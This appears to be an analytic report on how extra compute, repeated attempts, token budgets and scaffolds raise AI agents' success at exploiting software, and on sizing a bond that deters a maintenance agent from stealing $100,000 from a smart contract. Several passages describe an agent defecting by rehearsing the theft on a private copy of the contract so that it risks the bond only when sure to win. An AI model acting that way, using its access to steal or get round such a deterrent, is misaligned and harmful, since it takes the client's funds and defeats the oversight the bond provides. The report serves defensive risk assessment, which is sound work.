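# How compute, repeated attempts and agent teams raise AI exploit success, and what this means for bounding an attacker's profit

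## Why an AI attacker's success rate is not a property of the model alone

An AI attacker is a language model equipped to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Researchers usually report an attacker's success rate, the share of test systems it broke into, under the name of the model. This is misleading because the rate also depends on the software around the model, the amount of computation used, the number of tries allowed and the tools supplied, and a real attacker may choose differently on every one of these. This is the main difficulty for anyone trying to make an attack unprofitable, because the sum needed to deter an attacker depends on how often the attacker would succeed.

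### Flaws, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do things its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working procedure for using such a flaw. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, but the tests of AI attackers deal almost entirely with flaws in software.

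A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the defender, who therefore cannot prepare for it. A one-day vulnerability is public, but the target's owner has not yet patched it. An attacker can start from a description of the flaw when exploiting a one-day, but has to find a zero-day before using it. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) counts both finding and using a flaw as exploitation, so a success rate on zero-days measures the two together.

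An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and acts again. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and divides the job when several agents work together. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and operators commonly pay by the token. A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use in one attempt. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends, whether or not the agent has finished. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training.

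A verifier is an automatic check that shows the agent or its operator whether an attempt worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can usually verify a break-in easily, because it gives them access or a secret they didn't have before.

### A bond against $100,000

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program can hold money and pay it out according to its own rules. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* uses Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack without a shopkeeper when someone inserts the right money and makes the right selection. The code is normally public, so a thief can take time to study a flaw, and once the money is taken, neither a bank nor anyone else can reverse the transaction.

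Suppose a company keeps $100,000 in a smart contract and hires an AI agent to do a week of maintenance on it. Before the work starts, the agent's operator deposits a bond. The operator gets the bond back at the end of the week unless the company finds that the agent defected, meaning it used its access to try to take the $100,000. How large should the bond be?

Write B for the bond and q for the probability that a defecting agent loses it. Write V for the extractable value, the most an attacker could take with a working exploit, p for the probability that the attack succeeds, and C for what the attacker spends on it. Defection does not pay if

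q × B > p × V − C

The left side is the expected loss of the bond, and the right side is the expected profit from defecting. The company chooses B, can use the contract's balance as a first estimate of V, and can roughly estimate q from its own monitoring. It has no comparable way to estimate p. If detection is certain and computation costs almost nothing, the bond must exceed $10,000 for an agent with a 10% chance of success and $60,000 for one with a 60% chance.

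V can also depend on the model. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded on one of its problems, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Claude took $3.5 million, because Claude also drained other pools with the same weakness. A count of successes would treat the two as equal. The $100,000 figure for the company's contract is therefore right only if the same flaw exposes no other funds.

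A more serious simplification in the inequality is that it treats defection as a single gamble, in which the agent risks its bond before it knows whether the exploit will work. Some targets do require that gamble, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures, which is one of the examples Wei and colleagues give. But a smart contract is usually resettable, meaning that an attacker can copy or restore it so that a failed attempt leaves no trace. The agent could rehearse on a private copy and attack the real contract only once it had a working exploit. It would then risk the bond only when it expected to win, and q × B would have to exceed nearly all of V. A company that cannot require so large a bond must again estimate p, which now determines whether the rehearsals are worth their cost.

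### What the probability depends on

For a given target, the success probability is a function of the whole attack system:

p = f(M, b, k, S, U)

Here M is the model, b the token budget of each attempt, k the number of attempts, S the scaffold, and U the tools and feedback the agent has. Nobody has a general formula for f, but experiments show how changing one input affects it.

The number of attempts is the input whose effect is easiest to see. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Zhu and colleagues ran a team of agents, all using GPT-4, against 14 real vulnerabilities in web software. Pass@1 was 18% and pass@5 was 42%. The model and the software were the same in both cases, so neither number is the success rate of GPT-4 alone. Zhu and colleagues treat the five-attempt rate as their main result because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

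The model still matters. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. A few more attempts by the older model seem unlikely to close that gap.

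But a model's name does not always identify M either. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed an easier simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version under the same name, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the network in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference. Luck is less likely to explain why the newer version completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, when the earlier version had never completed it.

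### The three kinds of test

Most of the measurements of f come from capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and simulated attacks on smart contracts.

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the agent has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a compiled program does, and the testers verify success by checking the flag the agent submits.

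A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which the agent has to chain together many steps to reach a goal. The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, has 32 steps, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates would take a human 20 hours.

In a simulated smart-contract attack, the agent tries to take money out of a contract on a private blockchain, often a copy of a real one frozen just before a historical theft. A program then checks whether the agent's balance has grown, so testers can express the result in dollars even though no real money has moved.

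All three differ from real targets, in some ways that make them easier to attack and in others that make them harder. AISI notes that its earlier ranges were easier than a well-run network because they had no active defenders and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The newer range, Zero Energy, partly addresses this. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network whose design went through a security review and in which the testers planted no route to compromise.

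Smart-contract tests use realistic code, yet their results vary widely with the choice of cases. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71.0% of a set of flaws drawn mostly from public auditing contests. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) objected that models may have seen those flaws in training. They collected 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested, ran five agents on each, and got no complete exploit in 110 tries. Their agents also had a harder task, because they had to work without hints, gather the tokens for the attack and finish with a net profit.

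Three months later, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a 43.7% success rate for the best agent on 200 historical cases, at $2.39 per case. That agent used a newer model, GPT-5.5, but the cases came from a public archive, so the objection about training data may apply again. For the company with $100,000 at stake, these figures would justify a bond of almost any size.

### What testers fix and attackers choose

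Testers have good reasons to keep their settings fixed. When AISI estimates how fast models are improving, it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task, in a simple scaffold, so that it can compare one year's models with the next. It states that this understates what the models can do. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including safety reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the number of attempts ranged from 3 to 30 in those that repeated attempts. No testers in the seven evaluations let the agent's instructions, training or workflow improve in response to failure.

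| Input | A setting in a published test | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget (b) | 2.5 million tokens per task (AISI) | Pay for more |
| Attempts (k) | Best result of 8 (Xiao and colleagues) | Continue for as long as the target allows |
| Scaffold (S) | OpenAI's own Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Try several, or write a new one |
| Tools (U) | A command line and a file editor (Xiao and colleagues) | Add others |
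| Model (M) | Whichever model is under test | Use the best one available |

The attacker's success probability is then the highest value of f that the attacker can reach by varying b, k, S and U, or somewhat less if it limits its spending. The attacker could choose the tester's settings, so with the same model, targets and access it can do at least as well as the published score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the related point that if performance was still rising when the testers stopped spending, the score is only a lower bound.

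An AI attacker's success rate is not always highest at the most expensive setting. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did 8 percentage points better on exploit tasks at low reasoning effort than at the highest effort. A tester who used only the highest effort would have reported a lower success rate than an attacker could get at low effort.

The attacker's gain from this freedom varies. Peng and colleagues compared ready-made scaffolds around the same models, and an open-source one beat the vendors' own in five of six comparisons, by a modest 1.7 to 5 points. Information helped much more in an EVMbench experiment they cite, where an agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% after people gave it hints. The company's maintenance agent may well resemble the agent with hints, because it has a week of inside access and whatever documents the job requires.

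Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker on a small budget could improve an open model. The model solved 58% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks in a single attempt. For under $36 of computing time, they raised its performance by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. The test used only 36 tasks, from a competition for high-school students, so the exact size of the gain is not reliable. Part of the gain comes from comparing several attempts with one, but an attacker whose target can be reset also gets several attempts.

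The model is the one input that an attacker cannot improve at will. Few organisations have the resources to train a new frontier model, so in the short run M can be no better than the best model the attacker can get. Safeguards also matter, because a customer of the public service would face them, whereas AISI switched them off for its Zero Energy runs. Retraining can still improve a model somewhat. When Wei and colleagues retrained theirs on 33 of its own successful runs, it did better on tasks it had not been trained on.

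A measured success rate can be out of date within months. On EVMbench's exploit tasks, OpenAI reports 33.3% for GPT-5 and 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later. If p were set to the first figure, detection were certain and costs were negligible, the required bond would be a little over $33,000. At the second figure, that bond would be nearly $38,000 too small.

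## Repeated attempts at the same target

The simplest way for an attacker to raise its success rate is to run the same agent again. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run against the same target can take a different route and may succeed where the first failed. The gain from more runs depends mostly on how hard the target is and whether the attacker can tell a working exploit from a broken one.

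### The formula for independent attempts

Suppose every attempt at a target succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.10, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%.

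The formula fits best when one agent attacks one unchanging target many times. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs of this kind, 100 for each of four models. Google's Gemini fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, so by the formula, the chance of at least one full success in two runs is about 98%. A small open model, qwen2.5-coder, declared the attack finished too early in 52 of its 100 runs. Repeated attempts can work around this fault because it occurs in only about half the runs.

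The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend for the Claude runs in the same experiment, because Anthropic's service was overloaded and cut 39 of them short. An overload probably affects runs made around the same time, in which case an immediate retry would often fail for the same reason as the first try.

Repeated attempts also have to differ to be worth making. Operators control this partly through temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperature for one model was 0.2 when it had a single attempt and 0.8 when it had 100. A tester who tunes an agent for one attempt has therefore not tuned it for an attacker who will make 100 attempts.

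### Estimating pass@k from a test

A tester who wants to know pass@5 could make five attempts at each target and count the targets that fell. The result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead use an estimator that has since become standard. The tester makes n attempts at a target, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If one attempt in ten succeeded, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them leave out the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The tester then averages the estimates over all the targets.

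Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate straight into the simple formula gives a biased estimate. Here, the observed rate of 10% would give 41%. The observed rate is sometimes above the true p and sometimes below it. Because the pass@k curve flattens as p rises, overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p lowers it, so the result is too low on average. The standard estimator is right on average.

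Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator is undefined when k is larger than the number of attempts per target. Ten attempts at each target therefore give no direct estimate of the chance of success within a hundred. To estimate that, the tester needs a model of how difficulty varies between targets.

### Easy targets and hard ones

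Repeated attempts can help by different amounts on two sets of targets with the same average success rate of 10% per attempt. If every target in the first set has a 10% chance of being exploited on each attempt, ten independent attempts raise the success rate to 65%. If attempts on the second set always succeed against one target in ten and never against the others, the success rate stays at 10% however many attempts are made.

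Real sets of targets lie between these extremes. Putting the average p into the simple formula gives the right answer only if all the targets are equally hard. Any spread in difficulty makes the true figure lower, again because the curve flattens. Extra attempts add little on a target that is nearly always exploited on the first try, and a nearly impossible target takes a great many attempts.

Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. After ten attempts, the chances of solving them would be nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. If each problem had the average probability, the chance would be 99%. On the full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, while the simple formula, which assumes every problem is equally hard, predicts practically all of them.

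*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar gap on 128 mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt, which would imply 96% after ten attempts if the problems were equally hard. The success rates measured on each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Switching to another model would not have helped much either. The success rates of Llama and Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, had a correlation of 0.80 across the problems, so the two models mostly failed on the same ones.

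The simple formula also overestimates success in security. Zhu and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 18% for their agent team on 14 web vulnerabilities. From this, the formula predicts a pass@5 of 63%, but the actual figure was 42%. Crudely dividing the targets into possible and impossible ones gives a much closer estimate. If each attempt had a 42% chance of success on six of the vulnerabilities and no chance on the other eight, pass@1 would average 18% and pass@5 would be 40%. With such a small sample, this does not prove that eight were impossible, but the 14 targets do not seem to have been equally difficult.

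The company with $100,000 in a smart contract has to protect that particular contract, so an average success rate can mislead it. Suppose p is 10% on a benchmark, and the company sets the bond a little above $10,000. If the benchmark resembles the second set above, the agent can learn whether this contract is in the vulnerable tenth by rehearsing the attack once on a private copy. If the contract is vulnerable, the agent's chance of success is close to 100% and the bond is about $90,000 too small.

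### Where the power laws come from

Interest in repeated attempts grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported results for up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming. The paper measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an agent running DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

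Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt with a better model. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

Many of the curves followed an approximate power law,

log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b

with a and b both negative and different for each model and task. A power law of this kind implies slow progress. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results would put coverage at about 65% after 1,000 attempts, so the last 750 attempts would add 9 percentage points. The simple formula, starting from the same 15.9%, reaches 99% after 27 attempts. Wei and colleagues found diminishing returns on security tasks as well, when they raised the number of attempts from one to ten on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges.

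By the formula, the failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this problem by problem, using Brown and colleagues' mathematics results and a second dataset on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce output its developer has forbidden. The failure rate did fall exponentially on each problem or prompt, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

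The average failure rate can fall slowly with repeated attempts because on some problems p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is very low. After k attempts, most problems with p well above 1/k have been solved and most with p well below 1/k have not. The average failure rate therefore tracks the share of problems with p below roughly 1/k, which may shrink slowly as k grows. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had p = 0.5, which gives the same average p, the failure rate after ten attempts would be about 0.1%.

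Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general result. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b − 1), where b is now positive, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Once pass@k is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate. An even spread has b = 1, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the failures. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve them. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the average requires this pile-up of very hard problems.

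The one exception in their data supports the explanation. Attacks on Llama 3 8B improved faster than any power law, and every prompt worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases to slow the average down.

So the power law describes a collection of targets, and a different collection would give a different curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks tend to produce power laws because their designers deliberately include a range of difficulties. The deployed smart contracts a thief chooses from were not selected this way. Many of them presumably have no flaw worth exploiting, so p is exactly zero for those contracts and the curve levels off below 100%. A model can also be too weak for a whole set of tasks. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, an older open family, 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem,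 and they solved none.

Kazdan and colleagues turned the same idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each problem. In their comparisons, this method predicted the results of many attempts far better than fitting a straight line to the early results on logarithmic axes.

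Even so, a forecast can depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. A beta distribution can match Zhu and colleagues' rates of 18% and 42% exactly, and it then predicts about 77% after 100 attempts. The crude division into six possible and eight impossible targets fits nearly as well but predicts 43%, however many more attempts are made. A defender can't tell from the two published rates which forecast to believe.

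Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent and has the same p, which they say excludes agents that learn from earlier failures. An attacker who passes notes from one attempt to the next may succeed more often than any of these formulas predicts.

### Knowing which attempt worked

A problem counts as solved under the coverage metric if any attempt is right, even if nobody knows which one. An attacker with a hundred candidate exploits, one of which works, needs a verifier to pick it out.

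Brown and colleagues showed how much can be lost without a good way to identify correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of mathematics problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then chose a single final answer for each problem, either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the same increase in attempts, so nearly all the extra correct answers went unused. Majority voting is especially bad at finding them, since an answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts never wins a vote.

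An automatic check that accepts or rejects each attempt does better, but its mistakes set a ceiling. Let τ be the probability that the check accepts a working exploit, and f the probability that it accepts a broken one. Each attempt yields an accepted, working exploit with probability τp, and an accepted exploit of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). An attacker who uses the first exploit that passes then succeeds with probability

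(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Iyengar proves the same formula for an operator who chooses at random among the accepted attempts. The first factor is the chance that an exploit that passed the check works, which does not depend on the number of attempts. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes the check, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

The table applies the formula to a check that never rejects a working exploit.

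| Chance per attempt (p) | Broken exploits accepted (f) | Success with 10 attempts | With 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 65% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 55% | 69% | 69% |
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 17% | 17% |

A check that wrongly accepts 5% of broken exploits causes minor problems on the easier target but severe ones on the harder target, where broken exploits that pass the check outnumber working ones by about five to one. Rejecting working exploits does much less damage. A check that rejects half of them but never accepts a broken one roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, and the maximum success rate stays at 100%.

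Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated attempts can raise success on programming tasks. They let models try until a program passed a short set of tests, then ran the passing programs through a much longer set. Programs from weaker models failed the longer tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

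They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does harm. When a false success did four times as much harm as a real one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. The model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

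A bond puts an attacker in much the same position. Suppose the maintenance agent's bond is $80,000 and detection is certain. A working exploit then nets $20,000, while one that passes rehearsal but fails on the real contract loses $80,000, the same four-to-one ratio. The best number of attempts for a modern agent attacking contracts could be quite different, but the bond clearly deters more when the agent cannot fully trust its rehearsals.

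Wei and colleagues treat the verifiers in cybersecurity tasks as perfect. This seems right for a stolen flag or a cracked password, and nearly right for a rehearsal on a private copy of a smart contract. In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues required a gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency so that agents could not pass with trivial trades. A rehearsed exploit may still fail on the live contract, because balances and prices may have changed since the agent made the copy. If 90% of rehearsed exploits still worked, a bond of a little over $90,000 would be enough where detection is certain.

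An attacker is worse off without a copy of the target to test its exploits on. It could ask other models whether an exploit looks right, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges. If the attacker tries its exploits on the live system instead, the defender may notice the first failure. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt at targets that cannot be reset.

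### Newer models gain less from extra runs

Xiao and colleagues plotted the simulated money taken by models released over the course of a year, with a separate line for each value of N in Best@N, which keeps the best of N results. Extra runs added less for the newest models than for those from a year earlier. The researchers attribute this to "more efficient sampling of the optimal trajectory", meaning that a newer model is more likely to find the best line of attack on an early run.

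Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per challenge than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. With ten attempts, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of them, about double the 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025.

The formula for independent attempts shows why the gain from repeated runs should shrink as models improve. Models start to exploit targets on the first run that they once needed several runs to exploit. Going from one run to eight helps most when p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is about 0.26, where it adds 65 percentage points. At p = 0.9, it can add only 10.

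The SCONE-bench curves are easy to misread for two reasons. Two contracts account for 92% of the money in the recent part of the benchmark, so a model that drains both on its first run can gain little more from later runs. The curves also use a logarithmic scale, on which a narrower gap means a smaller percentage gain but not necessarily a smaller dollar gain. An increase from $10,000 to $40,000 looks much larger on such a chart than one from $3 million to $4 million, though the second is over thirty times as much money.

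On contracts like those in the benchmark, a defender who runs a new model once may now come close to the success rate of an attacker who runs it many times. This does not hold for harder contracts. If the newest model succeeds in one run out of a hundred, eight runs still raise the chance of at least one success nearly eightfold, and a tester who stops after one run will almost always record a failure.

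## Longer attempts with larger token budgets

An attacker can also raise its success rate by letting each run go on longer. An agent in a long run can build on what it has already learned about the target, whereas separate runs each start from nothing. The gain can be large on hard security tasks, and newer models benefit more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

### What an agent does with extra tokens

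An agent that attacks an unfamiliar system spends many of its tokens finding out what it contains. It guesses where a flaw might be, tests the guess and reads the result. Most guesses are wrong, and a larger budget lets the agent try more of them or work out why an exploit that nearly worked failed.

Until late 2025, money spent on large token budgets was mostly wasted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and could not plan far ahead.

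AISI has since found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. This held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted effort is probably not the whole explanation. On The Last Ones, the simulated network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work.

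The ratio of tokens to human hours is not fixed, though. In May 2026, AISI had six capture-the-flag tasks that it estimated would take a human eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens each, or at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the same budget, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

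### How a run outlasts the context window

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Many current models have windows of a few hundred thousand tokens, but a run can use 50 million tokens.

These budgets are large partly because testers count the same text many times. A model has no memory of its own between steps, so the scaffold sends it the whole record of the run every time it acts, and the whole record counts towards the budget each time. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million tokens covers about 500 steps. Providers usually charge much less for text the model has just read, so a long run costs less than its token count multiplied by the normal price.

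The record would still outgrow the context window eventually. Scaffolds prevent this with context compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with something shorter. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a simple version in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized its earlier steps and the scaffold replaced them with the summary. This could repeat until the token budget ran out.

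An agent's summary of its work may omit an error message that seemed unimportant at the time but that the agent needs later. Some of the gain from long runs therefore presumably depends on how well the model summarises its own work. AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, but models in the same type of scaffold benefited by different amounts, so the model must matter.

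### Budgets of 50 million tokens

For the March study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of its own private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the agent acts and reads the result. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that testers usually allow.

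In AISI's results, every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula,

success rate ≈ a + c × log₂(b)

where b is the token budget, and a and c depend on the model and the tasks. This cannot hold for ever, since a success rate cannot pass 100%.

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and "might" reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so under the formula each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, another 30 points would take a total budget of about 2.4 billion tokens. For the company with $100,000 in a smart contract, the change from 5% to 30% would raise the required bond from $5,000 to $30,000, if detection were certain and the agent had to risk its bond before knowing whether the exploit worked.

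Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models were still improving at the largest budgets, while older ones leveled off earlier. AISI did enough runs to show the effect, but too few to estimate the success rate at each budget precisely.

The runs were cheap. At AISI's limit the average cost was around $10, and no run cost as much as $60. Irregular's averages went from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few close to $100. These costs add up for testers, who have to repeat many tasks many times, but they would be negligible for a thief targeting a single contract that holds $100,000.

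The logarithmic curve, like the power laws for repeated attempts, describes a collection of targets. It shows the share of runs that have succeeded by a given number of tokens. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that as many runs first succeed between 5 and 10 million tokens as between 10 and 20 million. AISI explains the smooth rise by saying that each larger budget makes more of the tasks solvable.

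A single contract can behave quite differently from the average. Suppose an agent needs about 20 million tokens to exploit it. Nearly all of the improvement in the agent's chance of success would then come from raising the budget from 10 to 40 million tokens, and almost none from raising it from 5 to 10 million. The company can't tell from an average curve how many tokens an agent would need to exploit its own contract.

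Models also seem able to do longer tasks when given a larger token budget. AISI measures this with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. When AISI described the task set in May, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

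### How much the models were still improving

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared security with other fields. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. For three of the benchmarks, these budgets are at least ten times what testers normally allow. Agents could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right. The team added AISI's existing data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones, where agents always learned whether they had succeeded.

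All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the cap of 50 million tokens. One of them was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so this result seems to conflict with the finding that older models level off early.

The definition of "still improving" explains most of this. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens, its success rate rose at a rate of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. That is only 0.3 points for the doubling. Each model made five runs at each of 71 tasks, 355 in all, so two successes during that doubling were enough to qualify. The result shows that no model had completely stopped improving, but some of the ten may have had very little left to gain.

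Extra tokens helped much less in some other fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average score increased by about 12 percentage points when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, it increased by only 0.3 points from 16,000 to 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, also showed a gain of only 0.3 points. However, testers already allow about 16 million tokens on that benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget to just under twice that.

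AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The experiment with feedback partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but on the other three benchmarks its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

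Agents can also stop making progress before they run out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, most failed runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line much as an attacker would, running out of tokens was far more common.

### Runs of 100 million tokens and more

The Last Ones takes longer than any capture-the-flag task, and AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens to attack it. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, three of five models were still completing more steps at the cap. The other two had stopped progressing: the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April was still improving at 100 million tokens.

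A large budget does not always get a weaker model past a difficult step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack with the same budget.

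The price of such a run varies far more between models than the result does. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models and on average did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

In the same month, AISI reported that on its capture-the-flag tasks the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens.

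The most demanding test so far is Zero Energy, the hardened network that both of OpenAI's Astra models took over. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. Both are less than half a percent of the $100,000 in the company's contract. A setup error helped the models somewhat by giving them more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

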